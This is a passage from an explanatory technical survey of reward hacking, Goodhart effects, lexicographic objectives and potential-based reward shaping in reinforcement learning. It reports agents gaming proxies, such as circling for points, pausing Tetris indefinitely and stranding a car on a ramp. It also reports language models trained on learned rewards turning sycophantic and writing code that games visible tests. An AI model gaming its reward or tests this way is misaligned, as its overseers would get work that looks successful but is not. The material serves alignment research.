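Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a similar failure in 2016, in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for finishing. Their agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, yet it scored about 20 percent more on average than human players. Human players usually try to finish and hit targets on the way, so their scores are a reasonable sign of how well they raced.

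More recent theory shows that even a small reward for an intermediate step can divert an agent from its objective. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses an environment with three states. The agent starts in a common state, and each attempt to leave succeeds with probability ε. It then reaches an instrumental state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move to the goal, where the reward is M. After the goal it returns to the common state.

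Take ε = 0.01 and M = 100. A full round lasts 102 steps on average and yields a true reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the proxy changes the reward in the instrumental state from −1 to 5. Under the proxy, full rounds yield 105/102 ≈ 1.03 per step, while staying in the instrumental state yields 5 per step. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst any policy can do. A proxy reward of 1 in the instrumental state, 1 percent of the reward at the goal, is enough to cause this.

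Marklund and colleagues trace the problem to two properties of the environment. The agent can't return to the rewarding state often, and it can stay indefinitely in a state that is useful but not rewarding. They prove the result only for this example, though both properties look common in real tasks.

The same mistake can occur even when no designer adds a heuristic term. When people compare short clips of behaviour, they may choose the one that ends in a more promising state, even if nothing good has happened yet. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a standard method of learning rewards from such choices gives each state a reward that reflects everything expected to follow from it. In the three-state example, optimising this reward again produces the worst possible policy.

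### Hackability

Those examples leave open whether a careful designer could find a proxy that is safe under any amount of optimisation. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a precise version of the question. Two reward functions, with expected returns J₁ and J₂, are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

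Two reward functions are hackable if switching from one policy to another can increase the return under one function and decrease it under the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may give the same return to two policies that differ in true value.

In one published example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, which is worth more. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but becomes hackable if the robot may act at random. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true objective. Cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic with probability 0.9 scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on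 the true objective, so the proxy ranks the better policy lower.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. On the set of all stochastic policies, in any finite environment, two reward functions are unhackable only in two cases:

- At least one is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return.
- The two are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order.

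The proof relies on expected return being a weighted sum of rewards. The weight on each reward is how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. If two reward functions are neither trivial nor equivalent, some small change in the weights raises one return and lowers the other. An agent that can adjust its action probabilities freely can make that change.

A designer who adds a heuristic term to a task reward therefore creates a hackable pair, however small the weight, unless the term leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged, as potential-based terms do. The corridor bonus of 0.1 changed the ranking, even though it preserved the optimal policy at γ = 0.9. Shuttling between cells 2 and 3 forever earns a higher combined return (about 0.62) than shuttling between cells 0 and 1 for a very long time and then finishing (about 0.53), though only the second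 policy reaches the goal.

Hackability is therefore a strict test. It counts disagreements between two bad policies that a competent agent would never adopt. It also counts policies that do badly on the proxy but well on the true objective, which training on the proxy is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may be too strict and that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking.

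Even if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only policies that are almost, but not fully, deterministic, an unhackable proxy must still be trivial or equivalent to the objective. This is because both sets leave room for small adjustments in every direction. With a finite set, such as all deterministic policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the objective.

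*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects that last result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. This excludes only unusual cases. The condition is needed because, along a line, each return can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay flat, so two non-trivial rewards either rank every pair of policies the same way or rank every pair in opposite order.

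The paper also proves the main impossibility result by a different method and extends it to world models, which are an agent's learned predictions of how its environment responds. On a set of policies with room for small adjustments, a wrong model almost always ranks some pair of policies incorrectly. Restricting the agent to a finite set of policies guarantees an exception for rewards but not for world models. An agent that plans with an imperfect model can therefore choose a worse policy even if its reward function is exactly right.

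### The geometry of the fall

Visit counts also help to explain why the objective often rises before it falls. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. The possible points form a polytope, a shape with flat sides. Each reward function corresponds to a direction, and optimising a proxy means moving as far as possible in its direction without leaving the polytope.

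A two-dimensional example shows the mechanism. Let x and y be the visit counts of two actions, with x, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ 10. The true return is 2x + y and the proxy is x + 2y. From (0, 0), the proxy rises fastest in the direction (1, 2), which also raises the true return. This path meets the line x + y = 10 at (3.33, 6.67). From there, the only way to raise the proxy further is to move along the line towards (0, 10), which lowers the true return.

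| Point | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (3.33, 6.67) | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| (0, 10) | 20 | 10 |

The best point for the true reward is (10, 0), with a true return of 20, at the other end of the same side. The path slides to one end or the other depending on whether the proxy puts more weight on x or on y. A tiny change in the proxy can cause a large change in the result, since 1.01x + y leads to the best point while x + 1.01y leads away from it. In Marklund and colleagues' example, a small reward for the means has this effect.

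Karwowski and colleagues give an early-stopping rule for a designer who knows that the angle between the true reward and the proxy is at most θ. Movement at an angle φ from the proxy can't lower the true return as long as φ + θ is at most 90 degrees, so the agent should stop at the first turn that would take the sum above 90. In the example, θ is 36.9 degrees, and sliding along the side makes an angle of 71.6 degrees with the proxy. The sum is 108.4, so the agent stops at (3.33, 6.67) and keeps its true return of 13.3.

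The rule is cautious because it guards against the worst true reward within the angle θ. If the proxy in the example had been exactly right, stopping at the side would have lost a sixth of the attainable return. In the experiments of Karwowski and colleagues, early stopping prevented every fall but lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average. A designer also has to know a limit for θ, and it isn't clear how to get one in a realistic task.

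To measure how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true return, they generated small environments, including grids and random networks, with up to 512 states. For each environment, they drew a true reward at random, made a series of proxies increasingly different from it, and optimised each proxy more and more strongly. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases. This shows that such falls can occur without a setup designed to cause them. Because the rewards were random, the result doesn't establish how often falls occur with proxies that people design.

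### Proxies that work only near familiar behaviour

Designers usually choose a proxy because it correlates with the objective in the behaviour they have seen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this correlation, measured over the states and actions produced by a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward on those states and actions is r, where r > 0. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy gives a lower true return than the base policy.

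This definition is more lenient than hackability. A proxy can be very wrong in situations the base policy never reaches and still count as a proxy. A fall in the true return from its peak also does not count as hacking if the return stays above the base policy's level.

One of Laidlaw and colleagues' test cases is a traffic simulation in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true objective is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary driving, the proxy and the objective are clearly correlated. But suppose nine cars are on a motorway and an autonomous car is waiting to join from a ramp. If it joins, all ten might drive at 25 metres per second. If it stays on the ramp, the other nine might drive at 30, which raises the average to 27 even though one car never arrives. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic policy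 and blood-glucose control and in a language model. In each case, the proxy was correlated with the objective under the base policy, but optimising the proxy led to a lower true return than the base policy achieved.

Their definition also gives a limit on the damage. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, and let D be the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new policy's mix of states and actions has moved from the base policy's. If the proxy return rises by g, the true return rises by at least

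(g − √((1 − r²)D)) / r

With r = 0.8 and g = 2, the true return rises by at least 1.75 if D = 1 and by at least 0.25 if D = 9. At D = 16 the formula gives −0.5, so it does not guarantee an improvement. If the new policy reaches situations that the base policy never reaches, D is infinite and the correlation puts no lower bound on the change in true return.

More capable agents tend to move further from familiar behaviour. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested this in 2022 with hand-written proxies for several environments, including a version of the traffic task. They varied the agent's network size, training time, action precision and observation accuracy. According to Skalse and colleagues, optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of the nine settings. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones, and sometimes this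 change came abruptly as capability increased. In the traffic task, agents with smaller networks let the car join the motorway, while those with larger networks learned to stop it on the ramp. Testing a weak agent may therefore reveal little about how a stronger one will behave under the same reward.

### Overoptimisation curves

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2023) measured the rise and fall in language models. Human ratings are too expensive to collect at every stage of optimisation, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold model's score.

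They measured the distance from the original model as d, the square root of the KL divergence. Two formulas fitted the gain in the gold score:

- for picking the best of n responses, d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the initial improvement and β how quickly it fades. Under best-of-n selection, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it returns to that level at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. According to Karwowski and colleagues' summary of the results, the score fell more gently for larger proxy models and for those trained on more data.

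In the selection example, where errors are independent and normal, the winner's true value is 0.92 to 0.95 times d for 10, 100 and 10,000 candidates, so it grows almost linearly with d. Errors of this kind make the proxy overstate the winner's value, but they would leave β in the first formula near zero. A clearly positive β means that the proxy's errors were of a more harmful kind. The experiment's main weakness is that the gold model is also a stand-in for human judgement.

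Newer results complicate the picture of a single objective that rises and falls. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained language models on learned rewards in three settings. They tracked both the quality of the work and a known way of exploiting the reward, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong (sycophancy) or writing code that games the visible tests. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with and without a KL penalty:

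| Measure | Before | After training | After training with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 |
| Code that games the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% |
| Held-out coding tests passed at first attempt | 31.6% | 37.1% | 34.8% |
| Length of summaries, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 261 |
| Summary quality (ROUGE-L) | 22.8 | 24.1 | 23.5 |

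Training increased both the quality measures and the exploitation. The KL penalty reduced exploitation, but it also made the improvement in quality smaller. The exact exploitation rates depend on GPT-4's judgement of which programs gamed the tests, but a rise from 4 to 57 percent is too large for that to explain. The reward therefore failed for a designer who needs code that solves the problem honestly, although it would appear to have worked if they looked only at held-out tests.

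## Fixed weights and strict priority

Stockfish's reserved score ranges work because minimax only compares scores. A learning agent sums its rewards and averages them over random outcomes, so a designer who wants the same ordering needs another method. One option is to train on J + λH, with λ small enough that the heuristic term H never outweighs the task objective J. The other is to keep J and H separate and use H only to choose between policies that tie on J.

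### When a small weight is safe

Suppose that every policy's heuristic return H lies between 0 and B, and that the best policy's task return beats the next best policy's by at least g. Then any weight below g/B leaves the choice of policy unchanged. Write π* for the best policy and π for any other:

J(π*) + λH(π*) ≥ J(π*) ≥ J(π) + g > J(π) + λB ≥ J(π) + λH(π)

The first step holds because H is never negative, and the third because λB is less than g.

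If the agent can choose actions at random, some policies come arbitrarily close to the best one, so g would be zero. But a mixture of policies never scores higher on J + λH than the best policy in the mixture, so the designer can measure g over only the policies that always take the same action in the same state.

The bound is conservative. In the corridor, every such policy except going straight fails to reach the goal, so g = 0.729. A bonus of 1 per step to the right can total as much as 6.163, so the bound guarantees safety only for bonuses below 0.118 per step, although the true threshold is 0.268. The bound is lower because it allows for the possibility that an agent reaches the goal without collecting any bonus.

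Similar reasoning limits how much task return is lost when the weight is too large. The policy that maximises J + λH can fall short of the best task return by at most λB, because it gains at most that much from the heuristic term. This bound is useful only if λB is small. In the corridor with a bonus of 0.3, λB is 1.85, more than the whole task return.

### Chance narrows the gap

A small fixed weight on the heuristic return doesn't guarantee that an agent will put winning first. If a win is worth 1 and the heuristic return never exceeds 1, a weight of 0.02 can't make a certain loss score higher than a certain win, but an agent usually chooses between moves with uncertain outcomes. Suppose one move wins with probability 0.60 and has a heuristic return of 0, while another wins with probability 0.59 and has a heuristic return of 1. The first scores 0.60 and the second scores 0.59 + 0.02 = 0.61,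 so the agent picks the move that is less likely to win.

The winning chances differ by 0.01, so only a weight below 0.01 is safe. With chances of 0.600 and 0.599, the weight would have to be below 0.001. Many positions have moves that are almost equally good, and a designer rarely knows the smallest difference in winning chances in advance.

With λ = 0.02 and B = 1, this mistake lowers the agent's chance of winning by at most two percentage points. The limit doesn't grow with the number of moves, because J and H are returns for the whole game.

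### A bonus with a calculated limit

In *ELLA*, Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh (2021) worked out a safe bonus for agents that follow instructions. Their agents act in BabyAI, a grid world with rooms, doors and objects, where a typical instruction is to put a purple ball next to a blue key. The agent receives the task reward only when it has completed the instruction. ELLA adds a bonus λ when the agent completes a simpler instruction that a learned classifier labels as relevant, such as going to the purple ball.

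ELLA gives a bonus for completing each simple instruction at most once per episode, which prevents endless circling like the bicycle agent's. If the episode succeeds, ELLA lowers the final reward by just enough to cancel the bonuses. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.015 at step 10 followed by success at step 50 lowers the final reward by 0.015/0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.022. The bonuses therefore increase the return only in failed episodes.

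The remaining danger is that a failed episode earns more than a successful one. Let T be the maximum length of an episode, r the reward for succeeding at the last possible step, and n the number of simple instructions. Mirchandani and colleagues require

λ < γᵀr / n

A failed episode yields a return of at most nλ and a successful one yields at least γᵀr, so failing never yields a higher return than succeeding.

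In one of the tasks used by Mirchandani and colleagues, T = 128 and n = 36. Success is worth up to 20, falling to 2 by the last step, so with γ = 0.99 the bonus has to stay below about 0.015. Such a small bonus may not help much, but they point out that knowledge of the task can raise the limit. If the designer knows that an optimal policy needs at most 30 steps and that an episode offers at most five of the simple instructions, the limit rises to about 2.3.

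Cancelling the bonuses after failures as well would also preserve the optimal policies. But every failed episode would then have a return of zero, and the agent would lose much of the guidance that the bonuses provide.

The argument compares single episodes, so it does not account for chance. Suppose success is worth 1, there is no discounting, and there is one simple instruction, so the limit permits a bonus of 0.5. A policy that succeeds 60 percent of the time and never earns the bonus scores 0.60. A policy that succeeds 59 percent of the time and always completes the simple instruction scores 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.5 = 0.795. The proof assumes that the agent can solve the task with certainty, which excludes this case. BabyAI does not quite fit that assumption, because the agent sees only part of the grid and has to search.

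ELLA sped up learning in most of six BabyAI tasks, with three training runs per method. It made no difference where the simple instructions were about as hard as the task, and it helped only slightly in a task with over 1.5 million possible instructions. ELLA depends on a classifier that recognises when the agent has completed a simple instruction. Cutting the classifier's training examples from 15,000 to 2,000 did no harm, but with 100 its accuracy fell to 66 percent and learning broke down. When Mirchandani and colleagues added a second exploration reward, their limit no longer applied, and they had to set the weights by trial and error.

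### Lexicographic order

Strict priority dispenses with the weight. Policy π ranks above policy π′ if

J(π) > J(π′), or J(π) = J(π′) and H(π) > H(π′)

This is called lexicographic order because dictionaries order words the same way, with the second letter mattering only when the first letters match. A third objective would break ties on both J and H, and so on. In the example with winning chances of 0.60 and 0.59, this order favours the first move, whatever the heuristic returns.

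In a finite decision problem, a small enough weight gives the same result as strict priority. With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many policies that always take the same action in the same state. Unless these policies all tie on J, there is a positive gap g between the best task return and the next best. If λ is below g/B, only policies with the best task return can maximize the weighted sum. Those policies have equal J, so the sum ranks them by H.

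No single weight works for every problem, though. Whatever positive λ a designer picks, a task could offer two options, one with task return J = λ/2 and heuristic reward H = 0, the other with J = 0 and H = 1. The weighted sums J + λH are λ/2 and λ, so the agent chooses the second option, although the first has the higher task return.

If J can take any value in some interval, no formula u(J, H) can combine the two returns into one number and reproduce the order. If one did, each value of J would have its own interval between u(J, 0) and u(J, 1), and these intervals could not overlap. Each would therefore contain a fraction that no other interval contains. But there are more values of J than fractions, so no such formula exists.

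Strict priority also leads to trade-offs that designers may not want. A delivery robot that follows it will use any amount of energy to raise its chance of arriving from 0.99 to 0.990001.

### Learning several values at once

In 1998 Zoltán Gábor, Zsolt Kalmár and Csaba Szepesvári published a learning algorithm for lexicographic objectives. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues generalised it in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and proved that their version converges. For each objective, their algorithm learns to estimate the return that follows each action in each state. To choose an action, it discards every action whose estimate for the first objective is more than a slack τ below the best. It then does the same for the second objective among the remaining actions. The 1998 algorithm uses no slack.

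*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving taxi with a customer waiting nearby. Its first objective is to break no traffic rules, and its second is to earn reward.

| Action | Expected violations | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 1 | 100 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 0 | 40 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 0 | 60 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 1 | 80 |

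The first filter leaves the two legal speeds, and the second picks 50 km/h. When the agent learns its estimates for the second objective, it has to assume that it will keep applying the first filter in later states. Otherwise its estimates would include money from speeding that it will never earn.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the agent ends up with a lexicographically optimal policy if it keeps trying every action in every state and meets some standard technical conditions. They also require τ to be positive but smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions. This presumably means actions whose values differ, because no τ could satisfy the condition if two actions tied exactly, and ties are the only case in which the second objective should matter. They acknowledge that a designer generally can't know the smallest difference in advance. Choosing a safe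 weight involves the same difficulty, so strict priority doesn't remove the need to know how close the alternatives are.

For agents that adjust a policy directly, Skalse and colleagues optimise the first objective quickly and the second more slowly, while requiring the first to stay close to the level it has reached. They enforce this with Lagrange multipliers, which act as weights. At any moment the agent follows a weighted sum, but the algorithm raises the weight on the first objective when performance on it drops. The priority holds only for the policy at the end of training, so an agent whose first objective is safety may still behave unsafely while it learns.

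### Planning with a known model

If the designer knows how the environment responds to each action, the agent can calculate the values instead of learning them. Value iteration does this by repeatedly updating the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. In 2015 Kyle Wray, Shlomo Zilberstein and Abdel-Illah Mouaddib proposed a lexicographic version with slack, which lets a lower-priority objective influence the choice of action even when actions are not exactly tied on the higher-priority one.

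Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs*, extended the method to objectives that depend on the highest cost of any single step in a journey. Their robot crosses a grid and sometimes slips into the wrong cell. Its first objective is to keep that highest cost low, and its second is to keep the total cost low. Most cells cost 20, but the robot has to pass through one of two gates, which cost 30 and 90. It chooses the gate that costs 30.

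A worst-step objective gives the second objective more influence than a total would. Once the robot has incurred a cost of 30 at the gate, further steps that cost 20 do not change the first objective, so many routes tie or nearly tie, and the total cost can decide between them. The experiment shows that the method works on a small grid, but Zhang and colleagues do not compare it with a weighted sum.

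### Projecting out the conflict

Comparing every action is impractical when a robot can choose from a continuous range of movements. *LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients instead. The gradient of an objective is the direction in which a small change to the policy raises that objective fastest. Among the directions that, to a first approximation, don't lower any higher-priority objective, the method looks for the one closest to the gradient of the lowest-priority objective.

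Suppose a policy has two parameters, and the gradients of J and H are (1, 0) and (−1, 1). Following H's gradient would lower J. The method removes the part of H's gradient that conflicts with J's and moves in the direction (0, 1), which raises H and leaves J unchanged. If H's gradient were (−1, 0), nothing would remain, and training would stall.

To avoid such stalls, the method randomly chooses how many of the top-priority objectives to include in each update, then follows the lowest-priority one among them. With two objectives, about half the updates follow J alone. If no useful direction remains, the method drops the lowest-priority objective and tries again.

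Qiu and colleagues also prove that each objective improves if the steps are short enough, but this result has little bearing on real conflicts. The permitted step length for an objective is proportional to the component of its gradient along the chosen direction. In the example above, the direction (0, 1) is perpendicular to J's gradient, so the permitted length is zero.

They tested the method on a simulated robot that should stay on a map, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, in that order of priority. The table gives average returns over ten training runs. The best possible scores are 100 for staying on the map and 0 for avoiding the obstacle. LPPO is the policy-based method of Skalse and colleagues, and LPA is an earlier projection method.

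| Method | Staying on the map | Avoiding the obstacle | Reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPA | 100 | −19 | 714 |
| LPPO | 100 | −20 | 740 |
| LPPG-RL without random choice of objectives | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| LPPG-RL | 98 | 0 | 427 |

Only the full LPPG-RL method reliably avoided the obstacle, and it earned less for the goal because it had to take a longer route. In a second task with two goals, leaving out the random choice of objectives reversed the priorities, with an average of 199 for the more important goal and 604 for the less important one.

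If the priority order is applied strictly, however, LPPG-RL ranks last in the table, because it scores 98, not 100, on the first objective. Qiu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to random exploration still present in training, and count the objective as met. This is sensible, but it amounts to allowing a slack of two points.

The same thing happened with a simulated humanoid whose priorities were, in order, staying upright, moving forward and saving effort. LPPG-RL scored 543 for staying upright, against 571 for an ordinary agent trained on a weighted sum. That difference may be noise, since it is within the variation between the five runs. LPPG-RL's only clear gains were in the lower priorities, where it scored 108 against 62 for moving forward and had a control cost of 16 against 27.

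### Near ties and slack

Learned values almost never tie exactly. In Alcaraz's example, two actions are equally good for the first objective, but their estimates are 0.999 and 0.998 because learning has not quite finished. Without slack, the agent discards the second action, however much better it is on the heuristic term. In effect, random error breaks the tie and the heuristic term has no influence.

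Slack solves this problem, but the losses it permits can add up over time. Suppose an agent is one step from a goal worth 1, with γ = 0.99. Finishing now is worth 1 and waiting one step first is worth 0.99, so a slack of 0.01 permits waiting. If the heuristic term rewards waiting, the agent waits, faces the same choice at the next step, and waits again. Each delay seems to lose only 0.01, but the agent never finishes, and J falls from 1 to 0.

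Skalse and colleagues prove that the loss on the first objective can't exceed τ/(1 − γ) in the long run. In this example the limit is 0.01/0.01 = 1, so the agent loses the full amount. To limit the total loss to 0.05, a designer can set τ = 0.05 × (1 − γ) = 0.0005, which rules out waiting.

Estimates are seldom accurate enough for such a small slack. Suppose an agent estimates the winning chances of two moves, each around 0.6, by playing games to the end. It would need about 7.7 million games for each move to detect a difference of 0.0005 at two standard errors. A slack large enough to absorb learning errors may therefore make the agent fail at the task.

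Alcaraz tested slack in a small taxi world. With a slack of one violation, the taxi took a short cut across a pavement and earned more reward, but committed one violation. The strict version did not take the short cut. The slack applies separately at every step, so it does not limit the total to one violation, although Alcaraz describes the setting as tolerating one.

The losses that slack allows can also add up during training. LPPG-RL has an optional slack that lets each update slightly lower a more important objective. Over a thousand updates, these decreases could become large even if no single one were noticeable. Qiu and colleagues set this slack to zero in their experiments.

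Another side effect is that an option the agent never chooses can change its decision. Take three policies and a slack of 0.06:

| Policy | J | H |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 0.95 | 1 |
| C | 0.90 | 2 |

If only B and C are available, the best J is 0.95, so C is within the slack and the agent chooses it for its higher H. Once A becomes available, the cut-off rises to 0.94, which excludes C, and the agent chooses B. A weighted sum never reverses a preference this way, because each policy's score is independent of the others. Under the slack rule, discovering a better policy during training can reverse the agent's preference between two policies it already knew.

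### A wrong objective in first place

Strict priority protects whatever the designer puts first, even if that choice is a mistake. Tom Murphy's *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (2013) presents a program that plays Nintendo games without being given their rules. The program uses a short recording of a person playing to find numbers in the console's memory that rise as the game goes on. It arranges these numbers in lexicographic orders, such as the level first and the position within the level second, and then searches for button presses that make them rise further.

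This worked well in Super Mario Bros., where progress mostly means moving to the right. In Tetris, the player arranges falling blocks and loses when the stack reaches the top. The program stacked the blocks badly, and just before it would have lost, it paused the game indefinitely.

The orderings were themselves a proxy for playing well. As Murphy describes the method, the program had no direct measure of that, so it inferred the player's notion of progress from the recording. Pausing left the values in memory unchanged, which the orderings ranked above losing.

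Strict priority only partly explains the pause. The stack was about to reach the top and further play offered no more points, so a weighted sum that penalised losing would probably have favoured pausing too. The two methods would differ earlier in the game. Suppose the penalty for losing is 100 points and the agent expects to earn 150 by playing on. With a weighted sum it would keep playing, but if "never lose" came strictly first, it would pause at the first block, however many points were on offer.

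Alcaraz found a milder case in the taxi world. One rule forbade speeding, except when a taxi was running late with a passenger in the evening. In a version with no penalty for time spent without a passenger, the taxi waited until evening to set off so that it could speed without breaking the rule. It committed no violations and earned the highest possible reward, though the exception was presumably not meant to encourage taxis to run late.

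Zhang and colleagues encountered the problem in their grid. A robot that has already incurred a penalty of 20 can wander among the ordinary cells forever without further penalty, but reaching the goal means incurring at least 30 at a gate. Under the first objective, the robot therefore does better by never reaching the goal. To fix this, they gave the robot a limit of 200 steps and a penalty of 1,000,000 for missing the goal.

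This penalty brings a fixed weight back into the first objective, but here the designer can calculate how much extra risk it permits. A better route can lower the highest cost by at most 70, from 90 to 20, so the robot will accept at most about 0.007 percentage points of extra risk of never arriving.

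## Progress rewards that cancel out: potential-based shaping

With a weighted sum or a strict priority, the heuristic term can still affect which policy ranks highest, so the designer has to limit its effect. Potential-based shaping removes that effect by rewarding progress in amounts that add up to the same total over an episode, whichever route the agent takes. The designer doesn't need to calculate a safe weight or know how close the alternative policies are. However, unlike a heuristic term under strict priority, the shaping term can't break ties between policies that do equally well on the task.

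### The theorem and its proof

The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives every state a number, usually a higher one nearer the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the potential. The proof needs only addition. If an episode of n steps passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

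[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, with the same power of γ and opposite signs, so the sum collapses to

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The first term vanishes if terminal states have a potential of zero. It also vanishes in a task that never ends, provided the potential is bounded, because γⁿ shrinks towards zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't influence because it depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies and the gaps between their returns don't change.

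In the corridor, let Φ(s) = 0.3s for cells 0 to 3 and Φ = 0 in cell 4, where the episode ends. At γ = 0.9, the walk to the goal earns these extra rewards:

| Step | Calculation | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.9 × 0.3 − 0 | 0.27 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.3 | 0.24 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.6 | 0.21 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.9 | −0.9 |

Their discounted sum is 0.27 + 0.216 + 0.1701 − 0.6561 = 0, so the agent's return is still 0.729. Stepping back and forth between cells 2 and 3 no longer increases the return. Each step back gives a reward of −0.36 and each step forward gives only 0.21, and over an endless walk the extra rewards again sum to zero. The return is therefore 0.729 for finishing and 0 for wandering, the same as without the extra reward. With the ordinary bonus of 0.3, wandering had the higher return. Multiplying the potential by 100 would not change either total.

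The γ in the formula has to match the agent's own discount factor. Suppose a designer leaves it out and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ(s) = 0.6s and Φ = 0 in cell 4. An agent with γ = 0.9 then gets about 1.40 for stepping back and forth forever and about 1.04 for finishing. Each step back comes later than the step forward it should cancel, so discounting makes its penalty smaller than the reward for the step forward.

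### What the necessity half claims

The converse of the theorem is that any added reward that is not potential-based changes the optimum in at least one environment. Such a reward may still be harmless in the designer's environment.

For example, no potential produces the corridor's bonus b for each step to the right. If one did, the moves between cells 2 and 3 would require γΦ(3) − Φ(2) = b and γΦ(2) − Φ(3) = 0, which gives Φ(2) = −b/(1 − γ²). But the moves between cells 1 and 2 would give Φ(2) = −γb/(1 − γ²), and cell 2 can't have both values.

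A bonus of 0.1 nevertheless did not change the optimal policy at γ = 0.9. But if the goal reward drops from 1 to 0.3, going straight returns 0.563 and stepping back and forth returns 0.616, so the same bonus keeps the agent from finishing. A potential-based reward would not change the optimal policy, however small the goal reward became.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reads the converse the same way and points out that a designer who accepts further restrictions can use other safe rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) derives the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. This set may include changes that are not potential-based, but a designer must know the task to use them.

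### Why the potential must be zero at the end

If an episode ends in a state with non-zero potential, the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) depends on when and where the agent stops, and the agent can influence both. Marek Grześ pointed this out in 2017 and proposed the usual remedy of setting the potential of every terminal state to zero.

Without this rule, even a potential that carries no information can make wandering more rewarding than finishing. Suppose the designer sets Φ = −2 in every cell of the corridor, including cell 4. Each step then earns 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2, wherever the agent goes. Finishing returns 0.729 + 0.688 = 1.417, but wandering forever returns 2. If Φ is 0 in cell 4, the last step earns 2 instead of 0.2. Finishing then returns 2.729, which is 0.729 more than wandering, the same gap as without shaping.

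Forbes and colleagues give a more general condition. At every step, the expected difference between the discounted final potential and the current potential must not depend on the agent's next action. The simplest way to meet this condition is to set the final potential to zero, but their method for exploration bonuses meets it in a different way.

The rule also makes the last step different from the others. In the corridor, where the potentials are positive, the extra reward on the last step is −0.9, so the agent receives only 0.1 of the goal reward. With negative potentials, any step that ends the episode earns a positive extra reward, even if the agent has just fallen into a pit. These effects can mislead an agent that is still learning, although they don't change the optimal policy.

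### A payment that works like an estimate

For simple learners, adding a potential-based reward is equivalent to changing the initial value estimates. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two agents that learn Q-values, which estimate the return that follows each action in each state. One agent starts with every Q-value at zero and receives the extra reward F. The other receives no extra reward but starts with Q(s, a) = Φ(s). Given the same experience, both agents adjust their estimates by the same amounts, so the second agent's estimates always equal the first agent's plus Φ(s).

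On the last step of the corridor, with a step size of 0.5, the shaped agent starts with an estimate of 0, receives 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and moves its estimate to 0.05. The other agent starts with an estimate of 0.9, receives 1 and moves its estimate to 0.95, so the two estimates still differ by 0.9.

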